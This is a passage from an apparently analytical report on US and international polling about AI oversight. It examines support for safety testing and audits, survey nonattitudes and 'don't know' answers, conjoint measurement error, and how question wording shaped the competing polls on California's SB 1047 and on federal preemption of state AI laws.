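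The Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults some of the same questions in the summer of 2025 for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*. Support was 79% for testing and 78% for audits. This sample found the objections more persuasive than the earlier one did. For instance, 60% were convinced by the argument that government should step in only after clear evidence of a problem, up from 51%. So support for testing doesn't seem to depend on people finding the case against it weak.

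"In favour" can describe fairly mild support, though. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the testing proposal above 5 and another 15% gave it exactly 5.

The group then surveyed 39 competitive states and congressional districts in 2026. In the district covered by the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado’s Battleground District?* (2026), 80% favoured a federal AI agency and 78% a treaty on large-scale AI. Both proposals had majority support among Republicans and Democrats in every state and district. The results show that bipartisan agreement lasted and wasn't confined to safe seats, but they can't show how common it is, because the researchers picked questions on which earlier surveys had found it.

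Fathom's *AI Governance*, which reports a US poll from spring 2026, also found broad support for safety. Fathom asked people to rate principles for a good future with AI, then stated drawbacks for some of them. 86% still considered it important to verify that AI meets standards "even if it slows innovation", and 87% considered it important to hold companies accountable for harm even if this exposed them to liability. The drawbacks were vague and fell mainly on companies, which makes them easy to accept. But along with the Maryland results, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety gap comes from an intense minority.

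### Who should regulate?

The Maryland results don't show which institution people would choose, because respondents judged each proposal separately, as an addition to the existing rules. If 74% of voters want a federal agency and 77% want an international one, at least 51% want both. That position is coherent, but it doesn't help a government that has the money or political support for only one.

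Dreksler and colleagues cite an even clearer example in their 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In October 2022, Gillespie and colleagues asked people in several countries about different ways to regulate AI. Regulation by industry, government and existing regulators together got 70% support. Regulation by government with existing regulators got 67%, as did a new independent AI regulator. Even regulation by industry alone got 64%.

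Survey results vary when people must choose between government regulation and self-regulation. In a 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 57% of US voters preferred government regulation and 18% preferred self-regulation. Two years later, US respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment favoured government by less than 3 points. The poll asked about this choice alone, while the experiment had respondents weigh it alongside purpose and level. The results may be compatible if Americans prefer government regulation but care much less about it than about safety.

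Support for international oversight varies just as much, and it is higher when the question doesn't mention what the country would give up. In the same 2023 poll, more US voters preferred international regulation than national regulation. In Fathom's poll, 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, until its risks are better understood. But when Fathom asked them to choose, 49% preferred international coordination and 41% preferred full US control.

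Dreksler and colleagues found low to middling trust in both technology companies and governments. In May 2023, only 18% of British adults had any confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, more Americans trusted technology companies (41%) than the federal government (27%) to manage AI in the public interest. In 2026, Fathom also found more trust in technology companies (61%) than in federal agencies (51%) or elected officials (37%).

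This is compatible with the preference for government regulation. People can trust a company more than a government department and still not want the company to check its own work, just as someone can trust an accountant and still want an audit.

Independent experts came first in Fathom's ranking, with 71%. Fathom ends its account by calling for third-party experts to have a "meaningful seat in AI oversight", so it has an interest in this result. Still, the result fits other evidence. Dreksler and colleagues report that in October 2023, 76% of British and 73% of American adults agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, while fewer than one in ten disagreed. Lundgren and Tallberg offered only government and technology firms as options, so respondents could not choose somebody independent of both.

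But "independent experts" describes people, and an oversight institution also needs someone to appoint and pay them and to decide what happens when they find a problem. The outside auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord might count as independent experts, and so might the staff of a federal agency. A government therefore can't use a high rating for independent experts to choose between the two.

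## Do people have opinions about institutions they have never heard of?

Many people will take a side on a law that doesn't exist. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. A third gave an opinion, according to *Nonattitudes* (1981), Smith's review of research on such answers. The share fell to about a tenth when the researchers offered "no opinion" as an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but very obscure laws, and 26% to 31% took sides.

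In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tried different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people answer such questions largely because of pressure created by how interviewers ask them and how they handle a "don't know".

British people also give opinions on things that don't exist. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, describes a YouGov poll in which 18% had a view on the imaginary act, with men twice as likely as women to offer one. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that Britons who said they were interested in politics gave more opinions on non-existent issues, while those who knew more about politics gave fewer. The effect of interest was stronger when people were asked about their interest first, perhaps because people who have just said they are interested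 feel they ought to have a view.

Respondents can base these answers on hints in the question. Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, an obscure law on bank regulation, and many respondents seem to have supported it because they inferred from its name that it would curb inflation. In the YouGov poll, 11% of Labour voters opposed repealing the imaginary act when the question didn't mention parties, compared with 24% of those told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, though both groups were small.

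A federal AI agency or a treaty inspectorate may be nearly as unfamiliar to poll respondents as a regulator the pollster made up. Someone might support an "independent AI safety board" just because independence and safety sound good. Their answer is evidence of what they value, but only weak evidence that they would choose this board over another.

### Guesses or mixed feelings?

The political scientist Philip Converse thought that many survey answers were close to guesses. He used surveys in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between rounds, yet the totals barely changed, and answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have built up over time.

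Converse proposed that some people had a fixed attitude and always reported it, while the rest had none and picked answers at random. This model fitted responses almost perfectly on whether to leave electric power and housing to private business, and fairly closely on the other issues. On this reading, up to 80% of people had no real position.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that most people have no ready-made answer but hold many relevant, often conflicting considerations, and answer from whichever come to mind. A respondent may have read about a biased hiring system and also had a bad experience with a government inspector. Her answer about an AI agency depends on which she thinks of when asked.

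The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers ask the same yes-or-no question twice:

- If Converse is right, people with an attitude always repeat their answer, and people without one repeat it half the time by chance, however long the gap. If half of all respondents lack an attitude, 75% will give the same answer twice.
- If Zaller and Feldman are right, stability depends on how mixed a person's considerations are. In a simple version, the person draws one consideration at random each time, and a share q of them favour the agency. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then q² + (1 − q)², which is 50% for someone evenly torn, 68% for an 80/20 mix and 82% for a 90/10 mix. Answers should match more often when the questions come close together, while the same things are still on the person's mind. They should also shift in a predictable direction after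 a scandal in the news.

The studies of invented laws fit Zaller and Feldman's account better. Sturgis and Smith reject the idea of a "mental coin flip". Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, found something similar with a real law that the public knew little about, the USA Patriot Act. People searched the questions for clues, so simple changes in wording changed the results a lot.

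Other critics of Converse, such as Christopher Achen, blamed unstable answers on unreliable questions rather than on respondents. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum from no attitude to a firm one. Converse and his colleagues expected answers to be most stable on concrete questions about familiar, everyday matters, and the appointment of AI auditors is far from familiar or everyday.

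Which account is right matters for policy. A government can learn nothing from respondents' answers if they are guessing, but if they are drawing on mixed considerations, the overall results still show roughly how those considerations balance across the public, even though many individuals would answer differently next month.

### "None of the above"

In a survey that Sargent and colleagues ran for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025, 78% of respondents considered it important to monitor the most capable AI systems. That group included people who rated its importance only 6 out of 10, just above the middle of the scale, but 48% of all respondents rated it 10.

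The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Neither partnership was as popular, but together they took more than half of the remaining answers, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have chosen "none of the above".

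Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. There was no separate "don't know" option, so people without a view had no other answer to choose. Their statistical analysis offers some support for this reading. Other things equal, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more had about 2.9 times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above", compared with people on less than $25,000. Men had about 2.6 times the odds of women. Better-off people and men also tend to say they are more familiar with AI, so this is roughly what one would expect if "none of the above" often meant "I don't know". But these groups might also trust such partnerships more.

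Evidence of distrust comes mainly from other surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 8 in 10 people wanted AI kept under human control, but respondents had little confidence in either political party to manage it.

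The RAND data also hint at distrust, which seems to be directed at private firms. Each extra point respondents gave to the importance of monitoring was associated with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above". But respondents who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose the US government or a multinational partnership over "none of the above". One might have expected the opposite if "none of the above" mainly expressed distrust of every institution.

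Some respondents may have had a clear preference that wasn't on the list. The question about monitoring gave a non-profit organisation as an example of a responsible overseer, but the later list had no non-profit. It also left out independent experts, who came first in Fathom's ranking of whom Americans trust. Other respondents may not have been paying attention. GovAI's *Appendix C* to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey reports that people who picked no examples of a technology from a list were more likely to have unusually short or long completion times.

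The phrase "manage and operate" is also a problem because operating an AI system is a different job from checking it, just as running a nuclear power station is different from inspecting one. A person could want a company to run the system and a federal agency to inspect it, or could want nobody to run a system more capable than humans. Sargent and colleagues chose the phrase because they thought the public would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and some proposals do restrict who may run powerful models.

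The "none of the above" answers therefore probably come from a mixture of people, many of whom have no opinion. If most have no opinion, a government can choose an overseer and explain the choice, but if most distrust every candidate, it should expect resistance whichever one it picks.

The 78% figure is easier to accept, because people can say that something is important without knowing much about it. Smith cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, although a third either didn't know whether the budget was balanced or wrongly thought it was. Those who called a balanced budget very important were less likely to know that the budget wasn't balanced than those who called it unimportant. So the RAND result is good evidence that people want somebody to watch over powerful AI, but it gives little evidence about whether they have a particular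 scheme in mind.

### Random error in conjoint experiments

People who do have preferences can still misreport them, especially when they have to compare whole proposals. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published conjoint experiments, on subjects such as climate agreements and immigrants, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Respondents made five choices and, moments later, faced the first one again. On average, only 77% chose the same way (range 73% to 81%). The researchers had removed people who failed an attention check, and nobody reported noticing the repeat.

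To correct for such errors, assume that everyone has a true preference in each pair and reports the wrong one with probability t. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

If agreement is 75%, t is about 0.15. The observed share choosing an option consists of people who prefer it and report this correctly, plus people who prefer the alternative and slip:

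observed share = true share × (1 − t) + (1 − true share) × t

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − t) / (1 − 2t)

To correct a gap between two shares, we only have to divide it by 1 − 2t, or about 0.7, because the t in the numerator cancels out. The 12-point gap in favour of safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment would become about 17 points, and the 3-point gap in favour of government about 4. These figures are only illustrative, because the 75% agreement rate comes from other experiments. With the lowest and highest agreement rates that Clayton and colleagues found, the safety gap would be between 15 and 18 points.

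Random error can also distort comparisons between countries if people in one country answer less consistently than people in another, but it probably can't explain the largest differences. Lundgren and Tallberg found a safety gap of 3 points in India and 21 in Germany. Even if Indian respondents would have repeated only 55% of their choices when asked again, correcting for random error would raise their gap to just 9 or 10 points.

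The correction removes noise but not bias, because it assumes that people are equally likely to err in either direction and that their errors are unrelated to their preferences. Someone who picks "safety" every time because it sounds respectable will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the bias. The correction can even magnify it. If 5 of the 12 points came from the appeal of the word "safety", that appeal would account for 7 of the 17 points in the corrected gap.

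It also assumes that everyone has a preference and sometimes misreports it. If half of respondents had no preference and chose at random, while the other half always reported theirs correctly, people would still repeat 75% of their choices. The 12-point gap would then be the average of a 24-point gap among people with preferences and no gap among the rest. The data therefore fit either a moderate preference across the whole public or a stronger one in half of it.

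Ordinary questions are more reliable than conjoint choices. When Clayton and colleagues asked the same people again about a week later, 87% to 97% repeated their answers to ordinary questions about party and policy, compared with about 80% for conjoint choices. But those ordinary questions covered subjects Americans have argued about for decades, such as affirmative action and the size of government, so answers about AI auditors may well be less stable.

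### Dropping the "don't knows"

Researchers often let people answer "don't know" and then leave them out of the analysis. *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance* (Binst, Bircan and Smets, 2025) gives the example of Vu and Lim, whose sample shrank by 40%, from 27,901 people to 16,672. If 70% of the people left after a cut that size wanted an AI agency, they would make up 42% of the full sample, and total support could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, depending on what the excluded people think.

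People who answer "don't know" also differ from those who give an opinion. Binst and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey of 27,382 EU residents and found that people were more likely to give an opinion on AI governance if they placed themselves in a higher social class or felt more able to understand and influence politics. Dropping "don't know" answers therefore overrepresents these people in the results. Binst and colleagues explain the pattern with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people with status face more pressure to have opinions and feel more entitled to express them.

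Leaving out people who give no opinion also distorts international comparisons. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine places, the share who answered "cannot assess" to all six questions ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Without them, the survey would compare 93.4% of the Chinese respondents with 71.5% of the French.

"Don't know" can also mean several things. *Conditional Values* (2026) points out that the World Values Survey offers both "not heard of AI" and "don't know", and that someone who chooses "don't know" may well have heard of it. Some people who give this answer know the arguments and feel torn. Smith estimates that a third to a half of people who give no substantive answer are ambivalent in this way. They might have a lot to say about an AI agency if an interviewer asked for their reasons.

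*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) let officials answer "I don't know" to some questions about AI's effects, but not to those about regulation. Omitting the option avoids losing respondents, but it makes it impossible to tell officials with a firm view on a policy from those who formed one on the spot.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Even people who are sure of their answers may have different things in mind. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that across 25 countries a median of 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. People who have heard of AI may still not recognise it. Binst and colleagues cite research showing that people often don't notice when a service uses AI, and that many overestimate what AI can do.

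Experts haven't settled on a definition either, and Tahaei and colleagues describe the term's meaning and scope as still in flux. One respondent who agrees that "AI needs more regulation" may be thinking of a chatbot that gives children bad advice, and another of software that rejects loan applications. A pollster would count them as agreeing, though they might want different regulators with different powers.

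Naming a specific use helps, as Lundgren and Tallberg did with the workplace, policing and warfare. RAND was also specific, defining the most capable systems as those that rival or exceed human abilities. But in early 2025 most respondents had no experience of such systems, so they may have relied on films or news stories to imagine them.

### Better questions

The simplest remedy is a filter, which means asking people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. Smith reports that offering an explicit "don't know" typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. A filter may also screen out people who have a view but lack the confidence to give it, and Binst and colleagues' results suggest that these are more often people of lower status.

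Follow-up questions reduce this risk. Researchers can ask those who decline whether they have never thought about the issue, feel torn, or dislike all the options. They can then ask which way these people lean and report those answers separately. If RAND had asked everyone who chose "none of the above" for their reason, it could have measured how many chose it out of distrust.

Repeating a question shows how stable the answers are, but a single repeat can't separate people who guess from people who have a preference and sometimes answer against it by mistake. Asking the same yes-or-no question four times over a long survey could separate them. If half of respondents always guessed and the rest never made mistakes, about 19% of the sample would say yes twice and no twice. If everyone had a preference and made mistakes 15% of the time, about 10% would. But respondents might notice the repetition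 and try to be consistent. Repeating the question some weeks later is a better way to find out whether views last.

Pollsters could also ask about an invented AI law. If 20% of respondents take a side on it, a finding that 25% support a real but obscure proposal is weak evidence. The pollsters would have to tell respondents afterwards that the law was fictitious.

Knowledge checks test whether people have understood what they are judging. After describing a scheme in which companies hire their own auditors, for instance, a researcher can ask who pays the auditor. Interest in politics is a poor substitute for such a check, since Sturgis and Smith found that it went with more opinions on imaginary issues. (Teaching people about the scheme before they answer is a different remedy, and it may change their preferences.)

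Someone who fails a comprehension check may still have an opinion. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is. Similarly, a person can reject company-picked auditors on principle without knowing what an AI audit involves. Researchers can compare the answers of people who fail the check with everyone else's, rather than dropping them. If the two groups want similar things, the result probably doesn't depend on misunderstandings of the scheme.

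## How far does the wording decide the answer?

Someone with mixed feelings about AI oversight answers a poll question based on whatever comes to mind, so whoever writes the question can influence the result. In August 2024, opposing sides polled Californians about the same AI safety bill within days of each other. One side's poll found 65% in favour and the other's found 28%.

People tend to blame gaps like this on "framing", but they use that word for four different changes to a question:

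- The same option in different words. A pollster can call the people who check AI companies "safety inspectors" or "state bureaucrats".
- Different considerations. The question can mention biological weapons, lost jobs, both or neither.
- A different alternative. Respondents can compare compulsory audits with no audits at all, or with audits that companies run themselves.
- A different policy. One question might describe audits for every AI start-up, and another might describe audits only for companies that spend over $100 million on a model.

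If rewording the same option changes people's answers, those answers partly reflect the wording. The effect of mentioning a cost is harder to judge, because the reminder may improve the answers of people who had overlooked that cost. If the policy itself or the alternative to it changes, even people with firm views should sometimes answer differently. Treating all four kinds of change as framing effects makes public opinion look less stable than it is.

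### Three descriptions of one bill

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models write safety plans to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. As Garrison Lovely explained in The American Prospect, it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than any known model was thought to have cost. The state attorney general could sue a developer whose model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety if the developer had ignored its own plan or the plan fell short of industry best practice.

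The two organisations behind the August polls had opposite interests. The AI Policy Institute wants stricter regulation and describes its mission as channelling Americans' feelings about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action". The California Chamber of Commerce represents businesses and opposed the bill. In September the institute ran another poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. The results are in the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

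The table compares the joint question with two others, one written by each side alone. The July question from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, comes from its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The Chamber's question comes from *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, by its pollster, Rosenblatt (2024).

| Poll | What the bill would do | Case for | Case against | Support | Oppose |
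|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, institute alone | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons | Red tape; less innovation; companies leaving; harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| August, Chamber | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed; potentially fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars | None | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
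| September, joint | Require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue | Protection from cyberattacks and biological weapons | Power concentrated in a few companies; harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

Chance and changing opinion can't explain the Chamber's result. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of August 4 and 5 found 65% support, and the Chamber's pollster started work four days later. The two results differ by 37 points, and the margin of error for that difference is about 6.

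The Chamber's question used loaded words and gave no argument for the bill. It also came straight after an item saying AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California. Its most serious fault was probably that it described a different policy. SB 1047 would not have applied to a small start-up, because a small start-up doesn't spend $100 million on training one model. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Lovely that the question described "a made-up bill". The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Someone could consistently reject the law in the Chamber's question and support SB 1047. The 28% is therefore poor evidence about support for SB 1047, though it may be fair evidence that few Californians want a law that would bankrupt start-ups.

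The institute's main July question also had problems. Its wording described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents less appealing. It also left out the new state agency, which the Chamber had led with. When the institute's respondents rated eight parts of the bill separately, the agency was the least popular, with 53% support, compared with 74% for safety measures in general.

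Support was also softer than 59% suggests. In the July poll, only 47% said state legislators should vote for the bill, and 38% weren't sure.

### The joint poll

The joint question fixed some of these faults. It mentioned the new board and the attorney general's power to sue, and Ball had a say in how the opponents' case was worded. Support was still 62%, close to the institute's own earlier results. This makes it much less likely that those results came mainly from slanted wording.

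However, the bill's 37-point lead shrank on later items in the same poll. After respondents saw a longer list of arguments, including that legislators should concentrate on current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents, a lead of 26 points. Another item named prominent people and groups on each side, and the split became 48% to 33%, a lead of 15 points.

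The names seem to have mattered mostly to Democrats. Between the last two items, the share of Democrats siding with supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while the Republican share barely changed, from 46% to 47%. The listed critics included two leading Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and the listed supporters included Elon Musk. Following politicians one trusts isn't foolish when a bill is technical, but it means a poll taken before they speak out may be a poor guide to opinion afterwards.

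These falls don't measure the effect of any one change, because the same people answered all three items and the later ones asked whom they agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill. The institute reported in its headline that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, but on the last item the ratio was about 1.5.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his objection that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it targeted only large, expensive models. The Chamber had told poll respondents that the bill would hit small companies, but CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto despite Newsom's different objection.

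Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law requires transparency and reports of critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack by an OpenAI system. CBS News's *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes a new bill that would slow AI development. Voters never decided on SB 1047 themselves, so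 none of this shows which poll was right.

### One national policy, or no state laws?

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, and two polls seemed to show opposite majorities. The first was sponsored by TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, which would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% of 1,978 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development and 29% preferred fifty states mandating their own. The poll offered no "don't know" option.

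Respondents then answered twelve more questions, most of which included arguments for TechNet's position, such as that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills in a year and that fragmented laws might help China. Only one question included the case for state laws, in a single sentence. When TechNet then repeated the original choice, 75% preferred a national policy, the figure it put at the top of its findings. The arguments seem to have raised support by only about 4 points, although some respondents may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

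The second sponsor was the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes overriding state laws because it sees them as protecting families and children. It asked voters about a provision, to be added to a military spending bill, that would block states from regulating AI. In the institute's *Poll*, 57% opposed it, 19% favoured it and 24% were unsure.

Both results can be true. If 71% of voters prefer a national policy and 57% oppose blocking the states, at least 28% must hold both views, because the two shares add up to 128%. There is nothing odd about that combination. TechNet's question didn't say that states would lose their powers, and the family institute's question didn't say that federal rules would replace the state ones. A voter who wants Congress to write the rules, and wants states free to act until it does, would side with the majority in both polls.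 (Some people may also have objected to using a military bill for this purpose.)

A question from June 2026 offered that middle position. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that 50% of likely voters wanted states to be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not let them regulate AI, and 14% were unsure. Leaving out the unsure, 77% chose an answer compatible with eventually having only national rules, and 81% didn't want to block the states now, compared with an equivalent figure of 75% in the family institute's poll. Three sponsors with different interests therefore got fairly similar results.

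The same pattern had already appeared in California. The Chamber found that 51% thought AI policy was best made at the federal level and 25% at the state level. But in the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tests the effect of wording more directly than most polls. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and compared their answers to eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. The last three questions in the table were about a single proposal, so the right-hand column shows opposition to it in those rows.

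| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
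| A formal review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The average level of support is 67%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the eight results typically lie from that average, is:

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − 67.1)² / 7) = √(239 / 7) ≈ 5.8 points

The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.1 points (4.2 / 1.96). The spread of the results, 5.8 points, is almost three times that. If some questions went to only half the sample, as the report suggests, their standard error would be about 3 points, still well below 5.8. Quoting one of these percentages with only its margin of error therefore understates how different the answer to a similar question could be.

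The institute presents this as evidence that support persists across framings. But the eight questions also describe different policies and alternatives, so the 5.8 points don't measure sensitivity to wording alone. A person can support required tests and still think companies should write the standards. To isolate the effect of wording, the institute would have had to describe one policy in several ways to randomly assigned groups.

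The highest figure, 78%, also comes from the easiest comparison. *The AI Safety Majority* says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, but this one mentioned no cost to the safeguards, which would keep AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The alternative was to leave AI companies without additional rules and hold only users responsible for illegal acts. In a question that wasn't among the eight, the institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included a substantial case against them. Support was 55%.

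### When a better option appears

The June survey also asked three questions about building data centres in respondents' communities:

- 57% would ban them and 21% would allow them with no AI-specific rules.
- 38% would ban them and 47% would allow them with safety rules for AI.
- 73% would allow them with rules and 6% would allow them without.

Support for the ban fell by 19 points between the first two questions, although its description did not change. This would be expected if many people like a regulated data centre best, a ban second and an unregulated data centre least. They would choose the ban when the only alternative is an unregulated centre, but not when a regulated one is offered.

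If everyone ranks all three options and answers accordingly, at least 19% must hold this exact ranking. Only people who like the unregulated centre best and the regulated one least would switch in the other direction, and the more of them there are, the more ordinary switchers there must be. The regulated centre beats both rivals head to head, so it's a better summary of what these voters want than either figure for the ban.

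The fall would be a sign of confusion only if people had chosen differently between the same two options. Even so, the questions can't show which rules led people to choose the regulated option, because it combined safety and security requirements with transparency and help for displaced workers. Respondents may have cared about only one of these.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) goes too far in claiming that safety rules produce "majority support", because only 47% chose a regulated data centre over a ban. The institute also states that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a regulated centre, but the only alternative in that question was an unregulated one. When Democrats could choose a ban instead, they split 44% to 44% between the ban and the regulated centre.

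Most polls on data centres don't mention AI rules at all. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a university research centre with no obvious stake in the matter, found that 61% of Americans opposed one near their home in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in four months. That is close to the 57% who preferred a ban to an unregulated centre, so respondents may have been picturing one without special rules. (How people vote on real data centres is another question.)

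The institute found an even larger shift on advanced AI. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred required safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban, and an opponent that 21% do, so neither figure means much unless readers know what the alternative was.

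### Framing experiments

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of wording from the effect of arguments, because researchers show different texts to otherwise similar groups. University researchers did most of the work below, and they have less to gain from a particular answer than the sponsors of most polls.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of wording alone. American participants read seven or eight pages about AI in one of two versions. One used human terms, describing for example how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other conveyed the same content in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to views on who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety tests work. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no effect.

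Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society, so a single reading session can change opinions if the content is strong enough. They also seemed to lose confidence in safety tests, but this result is weaker because the questions about the tests differed before and after the reading. The experiment didn't measure what kind of oversight people wanted.

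In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some first read an invented political statement on automation and AI. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 points and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, so support for intervention varied by only about 9 points across the statements.

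A balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points compared with no arguments at all, although pollsters often assume that giving both sides has the same result as giving neither. Both sides' arguments drew attention to changes that many respondents had perhaps not considered, and on balance respondents wanted politicians to do something about those changes.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) similarly found that good or bad news about AI and the environment changed Americans' beliefs far more than their policy preferences. On a scale from −100 to 100, good news raised their view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points and bad news lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies averaged 42 without any message, fell by about 4 points after good news (which could be chance)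 and rose by 5 after bad news. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference.

Emphasising one danger doesn't necessarily distract people from others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, in which headlines about AI catastrophes raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and those about existential risk had the least. Support for the same safety law could therefore be higher when a question mentions children than when it mentions extinction.

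These experiments suggest that arguments alone didn't cause the 37-point gap over SB 1047. The two extreme statements in Battiston and colleagues' experiment produced a gap a quarter as large. People may be easier to sway on an unfamiliar bill than on the general idea of intervention, but the more likely explanation is that the Chamber's respondents were judging a different law.

### What survives rewording

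The most robust finding is that more Americans favour binding safety rules for advanced AI than oppose them. Among the questions here that tested such rules and described both sides fairly, supporters' narrowest lead was 48% to 33%, on SB 1047. Even when the Chamber asked a one-sided question, opponents fell short of a majority.

Sponsors other than the AI Policy Institute report similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in both the spring and summer of 2026 that about two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters chose rules even when they were told that America might lose its lead as a result. Change Research is a polling firm that works largely for Democratic and progressive clients, so its result is more convincing alongside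 the others than it would be alone. The preference for safety over innovation that Lundgren and Tallberg found among Americans is consistent with these results, although their experiment used quite different questions.

The exact level of support for SB 1047 varies between polls. Lovely's article and the joint poll give six figures: 77% in a poll for a co-sponsor of the bill, 59%, 65% and 70% in the AI Policy Institute's own polls, 62% in the joint poll and 28% in the Chamber's. Their standard deviation is about 7 points without the Chamber's figure and 17 with it. Comparing many questions from one sponsor can therefore badly understate how much the answers depend on who is asking.

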